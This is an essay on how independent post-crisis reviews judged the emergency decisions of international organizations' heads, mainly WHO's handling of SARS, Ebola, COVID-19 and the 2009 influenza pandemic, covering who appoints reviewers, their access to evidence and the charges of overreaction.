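# Independent post-crisis reviews of international organizations' emergency leadership

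## The emergency powers of an organization's head, and why they are judged afterwards

An independent post-crisis review is an inquiry in which people outside the chain of command examine how an international organization handled an emergency. Member states tend to ask for one when the organization's head has used emergency powers in a way that some of them resent, or has held back while a crisis grew. The reviewers read the records, interview those who took part, judge the decisions and recommend changes. The World Health Organization (WHO) went through such reviews after the influenza pandemic of 2009, the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 and COVID-19. The United Nations (UN) has faced comparable inquiries over Rwanda and Iraq, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) over the euro crisis. Some proposals call for a joint AI laboratory that several states would own and govern. No such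 laboratory exists, but its director could be judged in the same way.

WHO's 194 member states direct it through the World Health Assembly, its governing body, and a smaller Executive Board that the Assembly elects. The Director-General leads the permanent staff, known as the Secretariat. An assembly of 194 governments cannot run the response to an epidemic from day to day, so a good deal of discretion passes to the Director-General and the experts around that office. *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* (Heath, 2016) describes the same shift in disaster relief, refugee protection and the euro crisis, where officials and specialists now take decisions that once belonged to governments. These officials and specialists can act fast, but they are less subject to the ordinary political and legal checks.

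### What the Director-General can do

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding treaty under which WHO and states handle the international spread of disease. The present version dates from 2005 and came into force in 2007. Under Article 12, the Director-General decides whether to declare an event a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which is the treaty's formal alert. A PHEIC is an "extraordinary event" that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and that may require a coordinated international response. This definition is loose and sets no threshold of cases or deaths.

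Under the procedure set out in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event on its territory that may be a PHEIC. WHO can also start from unofficial reports and ask the state to verify them. If the Director-General thinks that a PHEIC is under way, he or she consults the affected state, and the two have 48 hours to agree. The Director-General then turns to an Emergency Committee of experts, whom he or she selects mostly from a standing roster. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected state, which may put its case to the committee but may not seek a postponement. The Director-General considers the committee's advice, the state's own information, a decision chart in the treaty's second annex, the scientific evidence, and the risks to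 health and traffic. The committee only advises; the Director-General makes the final decision and can declare a PHEIC over the affected state's objection. In 2026 a Director-General for the first time declared a PHEIC without the committee's prior advice. Amendments that the Health Assembly adopted in 2024 added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General also determines.

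*The World Health Organization's Emergency Powers* (Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal, 2022) points out that a declaration brings WHO no additional funding, and that the only express legal power it brings is to issue temporary recommendations under Article 15. These are non-binding advice to states. The Director-General may advise them to screen travellers, require vaccination, quarantine suspected cases or refuse entry, or may advise no specific measures at all. The advice lapses after three months unless the Director-General extends it, and it cannot run beyond the second Health Assembly after the declaration. States may go further than WHO recommends, but if they turn back travellers or goods, or hold them up for more than a day, they must inform WHO within 48 hours and give their health reasons. WHO can then ask them to reconsider but cannot make them comply.

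Governments have reason to fear the declaration of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Much of its effect does not depend on law, because travellers and consumers react to WHO's announcement whether or not any government acts on it. Other governments also often overreact. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal note that WHO has used its recommendations since 2007 to advise states against restricting travel and trade, but states have still been quick to close their borders. A country can therefore lose visitors and exports after a declaration that advises against such restrictions. Officials in member states and the Secretariat increasingly see a PHEIC as a punishment. During the Ebola outbreak, according to leaked internal emails, senior WHO staff worried that declaring one "could be seen as a hostile act".

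Epidemiologists can estimate how far a disease is likely to spread, but Heath argues that whether the estimate justifies extraordinary measures is a political question. Opponents can therefore attack a Director-General's answer as bad science or as politics without a mandate. Critics also judge the decision knowing how the outbreak ended, which the Director-General could not know when making it. Raising the alarm looks like overreaction if the disease turned out mild, and each week of waiting looks like negligence if it turned out deadly.

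### SARS and the powers WHO did not yet have

WHO acted as an emergency authority before any treaty made it one. The 1969 regulations covered only a short list of diseases. Under them, Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) writes in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, the Secretariat could share information about an outbreak only with the approval of the state concerned. In November 2002 a new form of pneumonia appeared, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which infected 8,096 people and killed 774 of them.

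The Secretariat, under Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland, issued a global alert in March 2003 without waiting for permission. David Heymann, then WHO's head of communicable diseases, later said that WHO had not managed to consult all its member governments or its own advisory bodies before the alert of 15 March. On 2 April, WHO's public notice *Severe acute respiratory syndrome* (2003) recommended that travellers consider postponing non-essential trips to Hong Kong and the neighbouring Chinese province of Guangdong. PBS (2003) reported that day that WHO had never before issued such a warning because of a disease. WHO also publicly rebuked China for its handling of the outbreak. The travel warnings eventually covered ten areas in Canada, China, Hong Kong and Taiwan.

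WHO extended its travel advisories to Toronto on 23 April. The SARS Commission, a public inquiry in Ontario, later reconstructed the episode in *WHO Travel Advisory*. WHO had not consulted Canada, and the advisory took Canadian officials completely by surprise. A senior WHO official told the inquiry that an advance email had gone astray, but the inquiry could not confirm this. Doctors in the city believed that the outbreak was already subsiding. WHO's criteria for a travel warning included at least 60 probable cases, export of the disease to other countries and spread in the community, but nobody had validated any of them for that purpose. Ontario's health minister flew to Geneva with a group of experts, and WHO withdrew the advisory after a week.

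The SARS Commission put Toronto's losses at an estimated $950 million, including $570 million in travel and tourism. The estimate comes from a briefing on the economic impact of SARS, so it probably includes business that the city would have lost to the disease even without an advisory. WHO was also not solely at fault. Ontario and the federal government had failed to share case data properly, and WHO, which dealt with the federal government, lacked a good picture of events in the city. WHO officials maintained that some cases had no traceable source and that infected people were still travelling abroad from Canada.

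WHO's right to respond to SARS as it did is disputed. Its officials cited the IHR, but that claim is hard to sustain because the regulations then in force did not cover SARS. Heymann was more candid when he called the response a "rollout" of how he hoped the rules would work in the future. Kreuder-Sonnen holds that WHO had no legal or political mandate to intervene in its members' domestic affairs. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal find an implicit basis in WHO's Constitution, which makes the organization the "directing and co-ordinating authority" on international health work. But they add that the Constitution also provides for emergency aid upon the request or acceptance of governments, and how far governments had accepted WHO's new role is open to dispute.

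Member states resolved the doubt in 2005 by unanimously adopting the revised IHR, which gave the Director-General express authority for much of what the Secretariat had improvised during SARS. The revision had been on the agenda since 1995, but in Völkerrechtsblog's *The WHO's new emergency powers* (2014) the political scientists Tine Hanrieder and Christian Kreuder-Sonnen call the "extra-legal" measures of 2003 the blueprint for the new rules. States also restricted whom WHO could address. Heath observes that the 2005 text has WHO direct its recommendations to states, whereas in 2003 it had spoken directly to the travelling public. The practical difference is small, since WHO must publish the recommendations, and advising states to bar entry to an area has much the same effect as advising travellers to avoid it.

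Kreuder-Sonnen sees this as part of a wider pattern, in which an organization suddenly takes on new authority in a crisis, citing necessity, and the authority then tends to become permanent. His cases, which include the UN Security Council after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the European institutions in the euro crisis, establish that this happens but not how often, because he chose them to show that the pattern exists. The possibility makes any later verdict matter more to the states concerned, because approving what a head did in one emergency may make it the rule for the next.

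### Why courts rarely judge these decisions

A democratic government that abuses emergency powers can usually expect to be taken to court, but the head of an international organization cannot, for reasons Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal explain.

International organizations can claim immunity in national courts. The treaty on the UN's privileges protects the UN from "every form of legal process" unless it waives that protection, and WHO's Constitution gives WHO the immunity it needs to do its work in each member state. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal report that every attempt to sue an international organization in a national court over the use of its powers has failed because of immunity. Their examples include the case that relatives of those killed at Srebrenica in 1995 brought in the Netherlands against the Dutch state and the UN.

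No government can sue WHO at the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, because only states can be parties to its contentious cases. The court can give advisory opinions on the law that governs an organization, but it cannot enforce them.

It is also hard to identify a law that the organization has broken. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, has drafted articles on the responsibility of international organizations. They apply where an organization has breached international law, and only states and other organizations may invoke them. A rule that grants loosely worded discretion is hard to breach, and it is hard to sue over advice that binds nobody.

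The law is weakest when an organization's head does not act. Some scholars argue that a power to act in an emergency carries a duty to use it when needed, but Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal describe this idea as far less developed than responsibility for misusing a power, and say that both lack a court to apply them. The IHR offer a claimant little help, because Article 12 requires the Director-General to determine whether an event is a PHEIC but sets no deadline.

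The treaty does provide a political route. Under Article 56, a dispute between WHO and a state over the meaning or application of the regulations goes to the Health Assembly. Member governments then judge the dispute, and some of them may have hidden cases, closed borders or pressed the Director-General to keep quiet. In some countries parliament reviews what the courts cannot, but Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal think the governance of international organizations makes similar oversight unlikely, particularly during an emergency. Governments that want to judge the head's conduct afterwards first need someone to establish what happened, and few of them can do that credibly themselves.

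### Accountability and learning

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Explanation, judgment and consequences can each occur without the others. A Director-General may give the Assembly a full account of an outbreak without anyone assessing that account. A panel may find that the alarm came two months late, with no consequences for the person who delayed it. Consequences can also come without a hearing, as when a large donor stops paying in the middle of a crisis.

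Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal define accountability more broadly, counting the withdrawal of funds as a form of it and damage to WHO's reputation as a source of it. They are right that reputation matters, since WHO depends on states trusting its advice. But rumour and hostile press coverage also damage reputations, and the harm falls on the whole organization, including staff who may have argued for the right course. The narrower definition makes it easier to tell what a particular review achieved.

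A learning review is meant to improve future performance, not to assign blame. One reason for this approach is that people who fear for their careers speak guardedly. Another is that a late alarm may be due more to a bad reporting line than to anyone's poor judgment. The drawback is that the reviewers may never ask who made the decision, or whether that person should answer for it.

Many reviews try both to learn lessons and to hold leaders to account. A Review Committee under the International Health Regulations (IHR), for instance, consists of experts whom WHO's Director-General appoints to examine how the regulations worked. Its report is technical advice that does not bind WHO, which makes it close to a learning review. But the Director-General must pass the committee's views on to the World Health Assembly or the Executive Board, where member states can use them to question the Secretariat's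 conduct. The committee on Ebola criticized the Secretariat.

The main reviews, by the year in which they reported:

- **1999:** independent inquiry into the UN's actions during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda
- **2005:** Independent Inquiry Committee into the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq
- **2010:** Council of Europe parliamentary inquiry into the handling of the influenza pandemic
- **2011:** IHR Review Committee on the influenza pandemic
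- **2015:** Ebola Interim Assessment Panel
- **2015:** Harvard-LSHTM Independent Panel on the Global Response to Ebola
- **2016:** UN High-Level Panel on the Global Response to Health Crises
- **2016:** IHR Review Committee on Ebola
- **2016:** IMF Independent Evaluation Office report on Greece, Ireland and Portugal
- **2021:** IHR Review Committee on COVID-19
- **2021:** Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, on COVID-19

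## Ordering the review: who commissions it, who sits on it and what it may see

Member states requested or approved all five WHO reviews that reported between 2011 and 2021, and the Director-General set up each one. Directors-General therefore helped choose the people who would judge their decisions. Three outside bodies, none appointed by a Director-General, also examined the influenza pandemic or the Ebola epidemic.

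### Who orders the review

The influenza review took the form proposed by Director-General Margaret Chan, who had declared the emergency herself. In January 2010, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the Executive Board asked her how to assess the response to the pandemic, and then approved her suggestion of an IHR Review Committee. The Health Assembly already wanted a first review of the regulations by May 2010, so the committee had to examine both the decisions that WHO's critics were disputing and how the regulations as a whole worked, using 18 health events other than the pandemic as samples.

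After Ebola, governments set more of the review's terms themselves. At a special session in January 2015, the Executive Board asked Chan, in resolution EBSS3.R1, to commission an assessment of "all aspects of WHO's response" by "outside independent experts". It wanted the result by the Health Assembly in May. Chan set up the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel in early March. In May the Assembly asked for a second inquiry, by an IHR Review Committee. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016) sets out the committee's subject, which was the part the regulations had played in the outbreak and the response. The panel left several questions to this committee, such as whether WHO needed an intermediate level of alert below a PHEIC.

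In May 2020 the Assembly adopted resolution WHA73.1, which called for an "impartial, independent and comprehensive evaluation" of the WHO-coordinated response to COVID-19. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus set up two bodies: another IHR Review Committee and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which had a wider brief. Both started work that September.

A resolution makes it hard for a Director-General to drop a review that becomes awkward, and it can set the review's question in words the Director-General did not choose. It does not make the review neutral, because the governments that vote for it were part of the response. The influenza committee ruled out assessing individual countries' performance in its preface. The Executive Board likewise ordered an assessment of WHO's response to Ebola but not of its members' responses. The Ebola panel replied that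 WHO consists of its member states as well as its Secretariat, and it criticized both.

The table compares four of the five WHO reviews. The fifth, the IHR Review Committee on COVID-19, came under the same treaty rules as the two earlier committees.

| | IHR Review Committee on influenza | Ebola Interim Assessment Panel | IHR Review Committee on Ebola | Independent Panel on COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
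| **Who ordered it** | Executive Board, on the Director-General's proposal | Executive Board (EBSS3.R1) | Health Assembly | Health Assembly (WHA73.1) |
| **Who chose the members** | Director-General | Director-General | Director-General | Co-chairs |
| **Members** | 29 at first, 25 at the end | 6 | 16 signed the report | 13 |
| **Main subject** | The IHR and the global response, including WHO's role | WHO's response at all levels | The IHR in the outbreak, and the fate of the 2011 recommendations | The response that WHO coordinated, including the timing of its actions |
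| **Working period** | April 2010 to May 2011 | March to July 2015 | After May 2015, to March 2016 | September 2020 to May 2021 |
| **Evidence** | Open hearings, written submissions, internal documents | Interviews, country visits, internal documents | Interviews, documents, an open survey | Interviews, commissioned papers, more than 100 submissions |
| **Power to compel states** | None | None | None | None |
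| **Route to member states** | Through the Director-General | First report to the Health Assembly | Through the Director-General | Co-chairs presented it to the Health Assembly |

### Who appoints the reviewers

WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* give the Director-General wide control over an IHR Review Committee. Under Articles 47 and 50, he or she appoints the standing roster of experts, including one at the request of each state, and selects the committee from that roster and from WHO's other expert panels. The Director-General also decides how many members to invite, when they meet and for how long. The selection should balance regions, men and women, developed and developing countries, disciplines and scientific opinions. Article 50 does not bar candidates who took part in the events under review.

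This gap caused trouble in 2010, because the Emergency Committee comes from the same roster. The 29 members Chan first appointed included John Mackenzie, chair of the Emergency Committee on influenza. The Review Committee elected Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, as its chair. In WHO's *Transcript of press briefing* (2010), Fineberg told reporters that he had learned of such double roles only at the first meeting, and that he understood Mackenzie was not the only member with one. A reporter objected that nobody should review a decision they had helped make. Fineberg agreed that "you cannot serve effectively as both the actor and the judge". He wanted members to disclose their roles to one another and withdraw from any matter they had helped decide. He applied this to himself as well, since he had informally advised US health officials during the outbreak.

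Mackenzie later resigned, and the committee thanked him in its final report as both a former member and a witness. Three others left, and WHO's *Members of the Review Committee* (2011) lists the 25 who remained. Most held or had recently held posts in national health services. According to their published biographies, members from Bangladesh, China, Nigeria and Samoa had led their countries' responses to the same pandemic. Sam Zaramba of Uganda had chaired the Executive Board at the session that approved the review.

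Several people had roles in more than one of these committees. Zaramba went on to chair the Emergency Committee on Ebola, according to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa (2014-2015) IHR Emergency Committee*, so the next reviewers had to consider a process in which he had taken part. Preben Aavitsland of Norway and Andrew Forsyth of New Zealand sat on both the influenza committee and the IHR committee on Ebola. One of the second committee's tasks was to find out what had happened to the recommendations the two had helped write. Its chair, Didier Houssin, had given evidence to the first committee as France's director-general for health.

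WHO answered that government experience and past consulting for WHO were "very relevant and important" to the committee's work. It has a point, because someone who has managed an epidemic can often tell a sound explanation from an excuse, and few people have done so. But such people also share a professional outlook. The influenza committee itself described public-health officials' conviction that it is better to err on the side of safety when facing uncertainty and serious harm. Reviewers who hold that conviction are likely to be lenient towards a head accused of overreacting. Financial declarations do not reveal this leaning. The committee's declarations covered items such as lecture fees, under $10,000 in total, that one member had received mainly from a vaccine manufacturer.

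For the Ebola panel, Chan chose a smaller group with more distance from the official response. Barbara Stocking, a former chief executive of the charity Oxfam GB, chaired it. Its other members included the head of Nigeria's Ebola operations centre, a Congolese laboratory director and the dean of Harvard's school of public health. None of the six held a post in Guinea, Liberia or Sierra Leone, the three worst-hit countries.

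By contrast, the co-chairs of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed COVID-19, selected its members, according to the panel's *Expert independent panel calls for urgent reform of pandemic prevention and response* (2021). The co-chairs were Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia.

Support staff matter almost as much as members, because they arrange the interviews, prepare the papers and often write the drafts. The WHO Evaluation Office supported the Ebola panel. Two officials led the secretariat of the IHR committee on Ebola, and one of them, Guénaël Rodier, is also on the committee's list of WHO staff who gave it information. The Independent Panel had its own secretariat, led by a Swedish ambassador on leave from his ministry. The panel's money came only from member states' compulsory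 dues to WHO, and its members worked unpaid.

### What they are asked, and by when

A review's terms of reference set out in writing the questions it must answer and the limits on its work. The Ebola panel had the most pointed terms, under which it was to judge the "timeliness, appropriateness, scale, effectiveness" of WHO's actions at headquarters, in the regional offices and in the affected countries. The Independent Panel's brief also included WHO's actions and their timing. The influenza committee had a looser instruction to assess the global response, "including the role of WHO".

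None of these instructions required the reviewers to establish which official had taken or delayed a decision. The Ebola panel called its work a "learning exercise for everyone concerned", and Fineberg told reporters that his committee's aim was to do better next time. All the WHO reviews were therefore mainly learning reviews, though a brief that covers timing lets reviewers criticize an organization's head for acting late.

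Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal complain that neither COVID-19 review examined how WHO should answer for its use of emergency powers. The accountability section of the IHR committee's report discussed only whether states had complied with the treaty. The Independent Panel proposed a stronger operational role for WHO but, according to Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal, no matching checks on it. The terms of reference explain only part of this omission, because the Independent Panel had the authority to examine WHO's actions and chose how far to pursue accountability.

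An organization's head can influence a review's findings by writing its terms of reference. The clearest complaint concerns a later Review Committee, which examined amendments to the IHR proposed by 16 member states. Third World Network, a non-governmental organization, argued that the Director-General's terms of reference had led the committee to comment on the proposals when it should have made technical recommendations. Critics had warned beforehand that the terms could discredit the amendments before negotiations began. Third World Network's account is partisan, because it objected to the outcome, which it thought would preserve inequities between countries. But the complaint shows why states may want to settle the terms of reference themselves.

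Deadlines mostly follow the Health Assembly's calendar, since a report that misses the May session may wait a year for a full hearing. The Ebola panel had the least time. It met in Geneva for a total of eight days in 2015, from 30 March to 1 April, 19 to 21 April and 24 to 25 June. Members also travelled to the affected countries and held interviews between meetings. To be ready for the Assembly, the panel wrote its first report before those visits. It delivered the final version in July, while Guinea and Sierra Leone were still finding new cases.

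The influenza committee took about a year, and Chan promised it more time if it needed any. Its report came too late to affect the emergency, which had ended in August 2010. The Ebola panel issued its first report early enough to inform a decision that the Assembly took in May 2015, but the panel had not yet seen the places where the response had failed.

### What they may read and whom they can question

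The greatest advantage of a review inside WHO is access to documents. The Ebola panel reported "unfettered access to internal documents", and its members signed non-disclosure agreements to see confidential ones. The influenza committee had described its own access in almost the same words four years earlier. The wording looks like a standard formula, which makes it weaker evidence than a separate account would be. Fineberg gave a separate account in May 2010, after the influenza committee's first meeting. He said that WHO had supplied every document the committee had requested, and that the only confidential papers he knew of were agreements with industry. Those agreements mattered a great deal because the critics' main charge was that drug companies had influenced WHO.

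Even with such access, reviewers must know what to ask for, and much of what they read may be the Secretariat's own summary. WHO staff wrote the influenza committee's briefing notes on the disputed subjects, including the pandemic phases and the severity of the disease, and prepared the summaries of the 18 other events. Under the non-disclosure agreements, members could read a confidential contract and draw conclusions from it, but readers of the report could not check those conclusions against the text.

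No WHO review could compel a state to give evidence:

- **Influenza committee:** its terms of reference said that states "may also submit comments", and Fineberg explained that his "witnesses" were simply people whom the committee would invite to Geneva.
- **Ebola panel:** it relied on interviews and written contributions, and its terms of reference gave it no power to demand either.
- **IHR committee on Ebola:** it invited interviewees and ran an open survey.
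- **Independent Panel:** it invited governments to send submissions and to contribute to its chronology of the pandemic.

The International Health Regulations (IHR) do not require states to give information to Review Committees, including the one on COVID-19. When a committee advises on standing recommendations (long-term advice on a continuing health risk), the Director-General may request information from a state, but the state does not have to supply it.

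Voluntary requests for information can bring few replies. Only 22 governments' missions to the UN answered the survey for the IHR committee on Ebola, although 196 states are parties to the regulations, and Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were not among the 22. The committee did interview health officials from Guinea and Liberia, but its published list of interviewees includes nobody from Sierra Leone's government. WHO reviewers can therefore learn much more about what the Secretariat knew than about what a government withheld from it, and they may blame the Secretariat for a delay that began in a health ministry.

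### Who receives the report

An IHR Review Committee's report reaches member states through the Director-General. Under the treaty, nobody may change the text without the committee's consent, and members who disagree may attach a dissent. But the Director-General may add comments, and so can present the findings before member states debate them. Fineberg said he had been "assured personally" that his committee's whole report would be public, and WHO published it.

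The two COVID-19 reviews reported to WHO's governing bodies by different routes. The IHR committee was to report on its progress "through the Director-General", according to the WHO notice in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Review Committee on the Functioning of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020). The Independent Panel's co-chairs briefed the Executive Board in October 2020, and the panel presented progress reports in November and January. The panel released its main report publicly on 12 May 2021, so governments and journalists had read it without an introduction from WHO by the time the co-chairs presented it to the Assembly 13 days later.

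### Three bodies that the Director-General did not appoint

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a regional organization of European states, requested an inquiry into the influenza response because some of its members suspected that drug companies had influenced WHO. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal describe how the Parliamentary Assembly summoned WHO officials to explain themselves, though it could not punish a refusal. Keiji Fukuda spoke for WHO at a hearing in January 2010, where parliamentarians questioned how WHO had come to declare an emergency and a pandemic. The Parliamentary Assembly adopted its resolution that June, 11 months before the IHR committee's report reached the Health Assembly.

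The inquiry moved quickly, questioned people in public and did not depend on WHO to choose its members. But it had no right to see WHO's files, which it needed to test a charge of hidden influence, and it spoke only for European parliamentarians. It called for more transparency and did not find wrongdoing. It also affected the internal review, in which the IHR committee later heard Paul Flynn, a British member of the Parliamentary Assembly, and Fiona Godlee, editor of the *British Medical Journal*.

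In April 2015 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, appointed a High-level Panel on the Global Response to Health Crises, which reported to the UN General Assembly in document A/70/723. WHO is legally separate from the UN and does not answer to it, but a 1947 agreement requires WHO to put the recommendations of UN bodies before its own governing bodies and report on what follows. The panel therefore had a formal way to reach WHO's governing bodies without having been appointed by Chan, and it could consider the whole UN system. However, Ban had helped to create the UN's emergency Ebola mission in September 2014, after WHO's response had faltered, so a panel he chose was well placed to judge WHO but less so to judge that mission.

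The third body, the Harvard–LSHTM panel, was self-appointed. The Harvard Global Health Institute and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) convened it, as The Week's *Ebola crisis* reported, with members from universities and civil society. It published in the medical journal *The Lancet* and needed no permission for its questions or proposals. Among other things, it proposed that the UN Secretary-General create a permanent commission to hold those who respond to outbreaks to account. But the panel had no right to see WHO's files, and no government had asked for its opinion, so WHO had no duty to reply. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal add that private bodies answer to their own donors and boards. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether such a body is judging WHO by WHO's legal mandate or by the body's own preferences.

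These bodies were also less separate than their origins suggest. Stocking briefed the UN panel at its first meeting. The IHR committee on Ebola interviewed a member of her panel, the chair of the Harvard–LSHTM panel and the head of the UN panel's secretariat. All four bodies concluded that WHO had acted late, but some of that agreement came from shared evidence and conversation, so it should not count as four independent findings.

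Governments can also investigate on their own. During COVID-19, several US senators called for hearings on WHO, and a committee of the British parliament examined its role. Large contributors have the most leverage because they can cut their funding. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal warn that WHO could become paralysed if every dissatisfied member state opened a formal inquiry.

### Whether it matters that the head appoints the reviewers

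Chan appointed both WHO bodies that examined Ebola, and both criticized the Secretariat. The interim panel went further and wrote that "independent and courageous decision-making" by the Director-General and the Secretariat had been absent in the early months. Appointing the reviewers clearly does not guarantee a favorable verdict. But many observers had taken the creation of the UN mission as an admission that WHO had failed, so reviewers who excused the delay would have damaged their own reputations. The appointment matters more when the verdict could go either way, as it could over influenza. An organization's head can then influence the judgment without appointing any loyal allies, because people who made similar decisions in their own countries will tend to find his or hers reasonable.

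A mandate from member states only partly meets this objection. In 2010 the Executive Board merely approved Chan's plan, and in 2015 it set the subject and deadline but left her to pick the panel. Letting the co-chairs choose the members goes further towards meeting the objection, because Clark and Johnson Sirleaf had public standing that did not depend on WHO. But Tedros had set up the panel they led, and whoever picks the co-chairs has a good deal of influence over who else is chosen.

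Publication is the most useful safeguard, and the influenza committee went furthest with it. It opened its plenary sessions to the press, so reporters heard the same testimony as the members. It also released its draft conclusions for comment before its last meeting. Outsiders could therefore compare the evidence with the findings and object while the text could still change, but so could governments and companies with something to protect. Publication cannot expose a question the reviewers never asked or a confidential document they misread.

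The most direct remedy is for the governing body to name the reviewers itself, which did not happen in any of the WHO reviews. The Executive Board could have tried this in January 2015, but its members would have had to bargain over the seats, and some represented governments that had their own conduct in the epidemic to defend.

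## Testing a charge of overreaction: the 2009 influenza pandemic

In 2009 and 2010 critics accused WHO of declaring a pandemic for a mild virus. They said it had changed its definition of a pandemic to make this possible, and many suspected that vaccine makers had influenced the decision. To test these accusations, a reviewer has to establish how dangerous the virus looked in the spring of 2009, compare successive versions of WHO's documents, and examine the finances and conduct of its advisers.

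### The two alarms

In mid-April 2009 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention identified a new H1N1 influenza virus in two children in California. On 23 April laboratories in Canada and the United States matched it to samples from Mexico. By the next day Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, most of them unconfirmed, and 59 deaths. The Emergency Committee met by teleconference on 25 April, and Chan declared the first PHEIC under the revised IHR that day.

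WHO had a second alert system for influenza, a six-phase scale set out in its planning guidance rather than in the treaty. The scale tracked how far a new virus had spread. Chan raised the level to Phase 4 on 27 April, Phase 5 on 29 April and Phase 6, a pandemic, on 11 June, by which time 73 countries had reported more than 26,000 confirmed cases. Critics focused on Phase 6 because it triggered some governments' advance contracts to buy vaccine. WHO ended both alerts on 10 August 2010.

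### The critics' evidence

By June 2010, France and the United Kingdom were trying to get out of vaccine contracts and selling unused doses to other countries, according to the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) editorial *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* (2010). Poland had declined to buy any vaccine.

In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, Flynn (2010), rapporteur for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), argued that official decisions and advice had distorted the priorities of public health services. PACE then adopted Resolution 1749, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), which cited "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had vastly overestimated the seriousness of the pandemic at the outset. PACE also regretted that WHO had been slow to revise its position, would not admit to changing the definition, and refused to publish the names and interests of the Emergency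 Committee's members. PACE was more careful about the drug companies, saying only that the lack of transparency had raised concerns about their possible influence. It blamed national and European Union health authorities as well as WHO.

The most detailed evidence came from an investigation by the *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London. Cohen and Carter (2010), in *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, examined the experts behind WHO's 2004 guidelines on vaccines and antiviral drugs. Fred Hayden, who wrote the annex on antivirals, confirmed that Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. His annex advised countries considering antivirals to stockpile them in advance. The experts who wrote two other annexes had also received money from drug companies. WHO published none of these interests with the guidelines, and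 Chan's office refused to release the experts' declarations to the journalists.

WHO had named only the chair of the Emergency Committee. Cohen and Carter identified three more members. One of them, Arnold Monto, had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from the vaccine maker GlaxoSmithKline in 2009.

This evidence shows that WHO did not disclose interests that governments had good reason to know about when they read its advice. It is much weaker evidence that those interests influenced the June 2009 decision to declare a pandemic. Hayden's guidance was five years old by then and covered the use of drugs, not the threshold for declaring a pandemic. A $3,000 fee to one member hardly shows that the whole committee gave corrupt advice.

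### Did WHO exaggerate the danger?

Harvey Fineberg's Review Committee started from the principle that critics could reasonably judge WHO only by what people knew at the time. Its May 2011 report relied heavily on a study of 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico between late March and 1 June 2009. The disease had struck young people disproportionately. Fifty-eight of the patients became critically ill, and 41 percent of those died. The report also cited an August 2009 scenario in which the US president's science advisers described 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle and upper figures proved five times too high. The committee concluded that nobody could be sure how severe the pandemic would be until well after governments had to order their vaccine.

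Some of this evidence fits badly with the committee's own rule. The August scenario came too late to inform the decision of 11 June, and the Mexican study was not finished in time for one taken in April. Both show how long well-informed people stayed worried. WHO's statements at the time are better evidence for judging the decisions, and they were fairly restrained. On 11 May, WHO wrote on its website that outside Mexico the virus tended to cause "very mild illness in otherwise healthy people". When Chan announced Phase 6, she said that she expected a pandemic of "moderate severity" and that most patients recovered quickly, often without treatment.

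These statements count against PACE's claim of vast overestimation, at least on severity. On the number of infections, however, Gerd Gigerenzer, a specialist in risk communication, told Cohen and Carter that WHO had no scientific basis for its estimate of two billion likely cases and kept it even after the southern hemisphere's winter.

WHO's restraint also left many people wondering why the alert stood at its highest level if the disease was moderate. The alert phases measured only the disease's spread, but WHO never made this clear enough. The committee faulted it for lacking a "consistent, measurable and understandable" account of severity. WHO used words such as "mild" and "moderate" without defining them, sometimes for one patient's illness and sometimes for the whole pandemic.

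The committee conceded that severity is hard to measure during an outbreak. Mexico at first hospitalized every known case to control the spread, while countries with limited hospital capacity reported lower admission rates, so their figures were not comparable. WHO had considered a fixed severity index in 2008 but rejected it because conditions varied too much around the world.

### Did WHO change the definition?

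From 2003, WHO's web page on pandemic preparedness described an influenza pandemic as bringing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, five weeks before Phase 6, WHO removed the phrase without telling readers. The committee accepted that the words referred to a feared pandemic of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections, and that staff had changed them in a regular review of the website. Doshi gives a different account in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza*, a 2011 critique in WHO's own *Bulletin*. He writes that WHO made the change after a query from a CNN reporter, and that the wording dates back at least to early 2003, when the world knew of only 18 human cases of H5N1.

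However, WHO declared the pandemic under its preparedness guidelines, and the web page had no bearing on the phases. The committee therefore compared the 1999, 2005 and 2009 editions of the guidelines. It found that none made severity an explicit part of the definition, and that WHO "could reasonably assert" that it had not changed the definition.

That reading is generous to the 1999 edition, under which WHO would declare a pandemic once the virus had spread between countries and disease patterns pointed to "serious morbidity and mortality" in some part of the population. This looks very much like a severity requirement, but WHO had dropped the wording by 2005, four years before H1N1 appeared. The 2009 edition went online on 25 April, the same day WHO declared the PHEIC, and the coincidence understandably aroused suspicion. But WHO had held expert consultations on the new text throughout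 the spring of 2008, so it cannot have started the revision because of this virus.

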